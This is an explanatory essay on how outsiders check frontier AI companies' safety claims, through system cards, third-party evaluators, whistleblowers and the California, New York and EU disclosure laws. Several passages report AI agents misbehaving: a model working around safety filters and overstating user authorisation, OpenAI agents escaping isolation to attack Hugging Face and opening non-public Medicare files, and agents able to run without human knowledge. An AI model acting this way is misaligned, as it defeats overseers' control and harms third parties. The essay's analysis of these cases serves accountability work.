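# Transparency, Whistleblowing and Third-Party Evaluation at Frontier AI Companies

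## Who can check what a frontier AI company says about safety?

Transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblowing are ways for people outside an AI company to learn how dangerous its models are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, while laws usually go by the amount of computation used in training. Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities, decides whether the results are acceptable, and then publishes an account of them. A legislator or customer who wants to know whether the account is right has little to compare it with.

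### What the company knows

A company can learn a good deal about a model before releasing it as a product. During training, its engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test several of them to see an ability emerge. They also make a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards and answers harmful requests. Anthropic ran its biological tests for Claude Sonnet 5 on several snapshots and a helpful-only version. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports the best score on each test as an estimate of the most the model could do. Nobody outside the company can repeat this with the public product. If that product declines to answer a question about a virus, the user can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer.

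Companies also deploy models internally, using them in their own work, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model. It reports that, during internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, but checking it would require the logs, the monitoring rules and some idea of what the monitor misses, all of which are inside the company. Models can also cause harm before they are released. Business Standard, in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped an isolated environment and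 attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Outsiders may also misjudge how fast the technology is moving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks that argument no longer holds once Anthropic's internal models are included.

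Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and they note that companies already withhold parts of their threat models for chemical and biological weapons (detailed scenarios of how an attacker might use a model) for fear of helping one. But an outsider cannot tell whether a company left a passage out for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

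### One claim and its evidence

Suppose a company says that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

Google made a claim of this kind in November 2025. Like its main competitors, it has published a safety framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, watches for models that reach them, and prepares countermeasures in advance. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough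 uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores on multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests are the easiest part of the evidence to check, but also the weakest. Outside groups wrote the tests, and Google ran them and published the scores. The model made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology, but showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting complex virology protocols. Someone with access to the questions could try them on the released model and compare the results. Google treats this knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for doing harm, so a low score is mildly reassuring, but a high score does little to establish whether the model is dangerous.

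More of the assessment depends on judgement. Google asked the model open-ended questions tailored to different kinds of attacker, and found that the answers were accurate but contained little new information and too little detail for a poorly resourced attacker to act on. Experts also worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to get more from the model than a web search would yield, and found that it mostly saved them time. The report gives conclusions for both exercises but no questions, transcripts, scores or marking scheme. This matters because Google found some uplift, in the form of time saved, but judged it insufficient. Readers cannot tell how much time the model saved or how much would have been too much.

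The most direct evidence came from a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google drew on preliminary results, but the trial had used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's account of it includes no figures. Google also relied on outside testers, whom it does not name in its discussion of these weapons. For chemical and biological risks, they found that the model might save time for people with technical training but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less.

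Two further details show how much readers have to take on trust. Google ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of the model and only limited extra tests on the final one, because it had concluded that the two did not differ materially. Also, a previous model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached Google's early-warning threshold for these weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it did better on some of the biology questions. Between the two evaluations, Google had revised its framework to, in its view, fit real-world harm more closely. The revision may well have been an improvement, but readers cannot tell how much of the change in result is due to the model and how much to the new threshold.

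Other companies have described their methods more fully. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and includes a bioweapons uplift trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic took groups of eight to ten people, hired through contractors, and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. An outsider can at least criticise the design of this experiment, since the groups were small and writing a plan does not show that someone could acquire a weapon. To criticise the result, an outsider would also want the plans, the rubric, and the reason for setting the pass mark where it was.

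*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines such tests across companies. It concludes that they provide no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, largely because the tests support only limited conclusions. Companies left out details, so it was unclear what some of the tests measured at all. Epoch AI thought that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing physical work. The results don't support a company's claim to be safe either, because the tests are too weak to rule out danger. Epoch AI considered Anthropic largely justified in adding precautions.

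Since then the claim has changed. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would give uplift to people with basic scientific training, and it switched on stronger protections. By September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. The company now claims that its safeguards will stop the public version from doing so. Anyone can try to get past the safeguards on a public model, which gives outsiders more to test than a private trial does. But they need the company's records to learn how often dangerous requests slip through in ordinary use, or what vetted customers do with the less restricted version.

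The company also largely decides how much testing supports a claim. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Claude Sonnet 5, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help), reasoning that the model was less capable than others it had already assessed. Its earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on both, and on red-teaming with a US government body. Reserving scarce expert time for more capable models is defensible, but it means two system cards from the same company can contain quite different amounts of evidence.

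Longer documents help outsiders only to a limited extent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, with sections on independent testing for these weapons and on whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that he often found scores he had no way to interpret.

### Publications, evaluators, employees

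Most of what the public knows comes from what the companies themselves publish. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report covers the risks from a company's models and practices as a whole. Anthropic publishes one regularly and uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the assessment. Only the company can supply this material, because only it has seen all of the training and internal use. Publication also gives critics specific claims to challenge. For example, they can ask Google why saved time falls short of its threshold only because Google disclosed the saving. But a company cannot independently vouch for its own documents. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

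Outside evaluators can check more if the company gives them access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before answering. OpenAI gave outside specialists this kind of access to check its claims about novices. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a beginner. Outside evaluators use methods the company did not choose and have no launch date to meet, but they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of this work as providing additional evidence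 for claims about capabilities and safeguards, which seems about right.

A handful of organisations do most of the work that later comes up in public debate. METR, a research nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022, tests what models can do without human help. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. It has tested OpenAI's o1, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, produced the virology test on which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023,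 according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government bodies with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed, which is the best evidence that outside testing does more than confirm what a company already believes.

Most of this is evaluation, which differs from audit. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, here usually what a model can do and how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI audit" for a broader exercise, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. For the bioweapons claim, an evaluator gives the model virology problems and reports how it did. An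 auditor asks whether the company ran the tests it describes on the version it released, whether it dropped runs that came out badly, and whether the people who signed off followed the framework. Prompting the model can't answer these questions, because they are about the company's records and staff.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Tests of public products could not have supported this conclusion, because it concerns what happens inside the companies. The companies could still ask for redactions,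 but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

Publication and outside access depend heavily on the company's consent, even where the law requires some disclosure, but employees can speak without that consent. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers may know things that are not in any document and that no evaluator thought to ask about. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can proceed, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies need much stronger whistleblower protections if the public is to believe that they follow their own policies on unreleased models.

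The protection matters because the worker takes the risk personally, whatever a company's whistleblowing policy promises. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, supports people inside AI companies who are considering whether and how to raise a concern. Even a well-placed employee usually sees only one part of a large organisation and may be mistaken about the rest. If an employee reports that a company rushed its biological tests, outsiders know where to look, but they still need the test records to find out whether the report is true.

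## Why would publishing a safety strategy make a company accountable?

A published safety strategy would make a company accountable through other people's responses, since the document cannot itself stop the company from doing anything. Outsiders can judge whether the plan is adequate and later compare it with what the company did. If the company fell short, someone with power over it, such as a customer, employee, investor, court or legislature, can penalize it. A company that expects this has a reason to write a good plan and follow it.

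### Where the argument can fail

The argument that publishing a safety strategy makes a company accountable assumes that the company's promises are specific enough to break. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such help. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards" instead, critics can complain about the filters but cannot show that it broke its promise.

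Outsiders must also be able to tell whether the plan is adequate, which requires some agreement about how dangerous the model is, and often there is none. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Like Epoch AI, it found that quick tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. If a company's own scientists cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders will struggle to show that the company responded badly.

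To hold a company to its strategy, outsiders also have to find out what the company did. Anthropic's history of its safety policy lists four ways the company fell short of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have caught them, and know about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

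Finally, someone has to care enough to penalize the company, and the penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking its promise. With competitors close behind, that gain may be large. Also, not everyone with power over a company wants it to be more cautious. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US Defense Secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its restrictions on military use of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

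### What the advocates propose

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they published what they did agree on in a TIME article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Their main argument is that democratic deliberation, which the companies say should shape AI policy, is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what the companies are building.

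Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, and that it publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety case, the argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists could then criticise the argument, though no regulator would have to approve it. Ball and Kokotajlo also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers. They thought transparency had fewer downsides than other regulation and would attract wider support, but they did not say who would act if a published safety case turned out to be poor.

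Kolt, Brass and colleagues argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that if developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, they can manage risks better and policymakers can write more targeted rules. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* adds that when capabilities are advancing quickly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately.

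Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law covering only the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a safety framework, certify that it was complying, and publish a system card when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. In the detailed text, Anthropic also asked that companies name an officer responsible for compliance and keep old versions of their frameworks for at least five years. It argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

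Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has more confidence in public outrage. He argues that events are moving too fast to wait for legislation, so staff should object loudly, journalists should investigate, and experts should explain what companies are doing wrong. He thinks this pressure works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff who lose faith in the company will leave.

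One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. By his account, the draft would have barred states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans, although Anthropic had said in 2025 that states could adopt its own transparency framework. The federal government could have halted the training of a model only by persuading a single court that the risk was imminent. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better. Wiblin thinks the main problem remains, because the promised changes did not appear to let states halt training. The episode is decent evidence that pressure can change a company's position, at least in minor ways. It is weaker evidence that publishing a strategy makes a company accountable, because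 the critics were working from a leaked draft.

### Objections and replies

A company can publish a great deal and still choose what to leave out and whom to tell first. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. The public first heard of it through an accidental leak. Anthropic brought in 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations to prepare defences, but no labour union and no civil society group working on AI accountability. Anthropic had a reason to start with companies that could fix vulnerable software, but people who might have questioned its plans had no say in them.

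Supporters of transparency would answer that the law should fix what a company discloses and when. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal does this by tying disclosure to when a company first observes a capability. Such rules make missing topics easier to detect than missing findings. Anyone can see that a required section on biological weapons is absent, but readers can't tell that a company ran six tests and reported four. Anthropic's proposed ban on lying about compliance might not cover such omissions either, because a company can follow its framework and still describe its results selectively.

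Publicity may also lead companies to make vague promises, because breaking a firm one is embarrassing. In one small example, the first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, and after missing the deadline by three days, the company extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of well. That is plausible, but the change also made another embarrassing lapse less likely.

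In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic put many of its plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic says it will grade its own progress in public, and that falling short will reflect badly on it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one result. The company had aimed, by January 2027, to build an internal method for getting past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A goal with a date and a comparison is easier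 to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

Publishing details can also help attackers and competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact its risk reports for legal, intellectual property, public safety and privacy reasons. Ball and Kokotajlo tried to limit the problem by asking companies to disclose that a model had a capability, without explaining how they had achieved it. They would also let a company report anonymously through a government body. Anonymous reports would inform the public but make it impossible to hold any particular company responsible.

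A different solution is to show the full document to a smaller group. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance. It also promises outside review if a report covers a very capable model and omits something important. However, Anthropic's own executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body with a say in choosing the board) decide whether the omission is that serious. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a writer who had worked on a study of AI companies' loss-of-control risks, favors companies opening up all their research. That would make rules simpler to write and enforce, but it would remove the protection that redaction offers against attackers.

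Publishing a safety strategy can change what companies do even if no one fines them for breaking it. Anthropic credits its policy with making it develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, because it had promised to have them in place before releasing more capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them in their laws. The most important objection, that publication without a penalty changes nothing, is therefore too strong as stated. Scorah and Petras raise it about whistleblowing, where they say disclosures "lose teeth" with few laws behind them, but it applies equally to safety frameworks. Part of the objection remains, because Anthropic says the filters came at a reasonable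 cost, and so they do not show what a company does when a promise becomes expensive.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's promise to pause training could have been very expensive. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. A year later, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

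The pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved it in the first version for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version loosened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then argue for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be unconditional.

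Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

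Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved a stricter security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular risk reports covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it might lower if others lagged, and it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

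Outsiders easily noticed the change. Anthropic published the new text with an explanation, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. News outlets reported that the company had dropped its central safety promise, and within weeks Williams and Freund had compared the old and new terms in detail. A May 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had already accused the company of weakening its promises. Publication worked well here, but a change to a public document is about the easiest thing for outsiders to detect. If Anthropic had kept the text and quietly applied a lower standard, they might never have known.

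Anthropic's main justification was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The company added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Williams and Freund also explain that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so may force it to stop work.

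Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to mildly favour it, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it will not honour. They still see a loss, because a pause would have credibly signalled serious danger and might have pushed governments to act. They think a risk report that admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

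The clearest harm to Anthropic was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* discusses how far the company broke its promises, and he later concluded that it had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's admission that readers could easily think the policy was a binding promise. He correctly notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, but that is little comfort to someone who took a job there because of the pledge.

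The critics won some changes, though Anthropic did not restore the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold for AI research after readers questioned it, and stated more plainly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Investors do not seem to have minded the change much. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day, before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The valuation reflects far more than one safety policy, but it gives other companies little reason to fear that a similar change would hurt them financially.

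Anthropic's own proposed law would not have helped either. It would make companies publish a framework and tell the truth about whether they follow it, but they could still rewrite the framework. Anthropic said in February that the situation it was worried about, in which it paused while others pressed on, had not yet arisen. That means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. To prevent such a withdrawal, a law would have to set minimum content for the framework or make companies wait before weakening it.

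Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as the sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei called the delay a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news and describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

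The pause is evidence that a company can stop without a binding pledge, and the share price suggests that stopping may cost less than companies fear. Criticism and the company's own worries about its models may both have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long. Under the old pledge, outsiders could at least have argued that a pause was due when the company did not want one.

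## What must AI companies publish, and do they keep their published commitments?

Frontier AI companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the law now requires most of them to have one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, each company writes its own framework, but the laws differ in who can see the results and in what a company risks by ignoring its own rules.

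### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful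 human oversight.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't specify what those thresholds should be, but it does require the company to follow its framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. The company can still change a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and the law doesn't prevent that kind of change.

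With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report covers only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

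The report is due when a company makes a model available to others, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it only uses internally. Large developers instead send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Reports of "critical safety incidents", which developers must send to the Office within 15 days of discovering one, are also exempt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies.

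The idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. The checking is the weaker part, because the law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to enter a company, demand its test records or test a model.

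A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report or makes a materially false statement about these risks faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, so the bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

### New York and the European Union

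Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires more detailed frameworks, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

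New York also gives its regulator more authority and resources. An office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The department could therefore respond to new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that large developers will fund the oversight, and that the final act has lower fines than the original proposal and no audit or whistleblower provisions. When Hochul signed the act, her office said the maximum fine was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

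The EU's AI Act covers models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The act describes developers' duties only briefly, so a Code of Practice sets out the steps in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined and has to show that it complies in some other way. Like SB 53, the Code covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation.

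Under the EU's Code, a company gives the AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model, but it publishes only summaries, and only where that helps in assessing or reducing the risk. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and explain the root cause. In January, Kodama and Chen expected the European Commission to begin enforcing these requirements in August 2026.

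| Law | Who is covered | What the company publishes | What goes only to the authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; regular summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
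| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York; most duties apply only to large ones | Safety framework, in more detail than in California; transparency report | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations that are deployed in the EU | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help with the risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

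### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened them.

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so the weeks between 18 June and OpenAI's discovery would not count. The law sets no deadline for discovering an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take longer to report than one with good monitoring and still comply. If OpenAI discovered the access on 1 August, a report was due by 16 August, and 10 September was 25 days late. If it discovered the access on 26 August or later, 10 September was within the limit. The law also doesn't define "discover", as a guide for company lawyers on Mondaq pointed out in January.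 The word could refer to an automated alert, an engineer reading the logs, or a lawyer deciding that the event qualifies, and these may be weeks apart.

Telling the Australian government would not have satisfied SB 53, which requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services. The law's 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because opening files puts nobody in imminent danger of death or injury.

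These deadlines matter only if the event was a critical safety incident, and on the known facts it was not. SB 53 lists four kinds. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, but here the model carried out the intrusion. Another is a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agent, but nobody was hurt. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. An unsupervised cyberattack could fall into this category, but only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The definition does not mention privacy, so stolen health records would count only if they could be valued highly enough as property.

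Only the remaining kind plausibly applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator would need evidence that the agent had misled OpenAI, not just accessed something it shouldn't have, and would have to explain how reading Medicare files made a catastrophe more likely.

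In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. California applied the definition to this more serious case and said that it did not meet the reporting threshold either, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his vetoed bill, SB 1047.

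The other two laws might not have done much better. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed before 10 September whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the event, but legislators modelled the amended act on California's, so it may not have required a report at all. The European Code seems more likely to apply because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, Kodama and Chen's example is the theft of a model's weights, so it is unclear whether a model breaking into someone else's system would count. If it did, OpenAI would have missed the five-day deadline.

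OpenAI itself now wants a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that SB 53 require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare case fits that description almost exactly. Monitoring would help with the slow discovery, but unless the definition of an incident changes to match, a company could detect such an event promptly and not have to tell anyone.

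A threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack seems hard to defend, because the law is meant to give policymakers early evidence of danger, and they should not have to wait for 50 casualties to get it. A reasonable argument for a high threshold is that a small office could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Singer and colleagues treat sorting incident reports as one of California's main design problems, though they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

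### Scoring the companies

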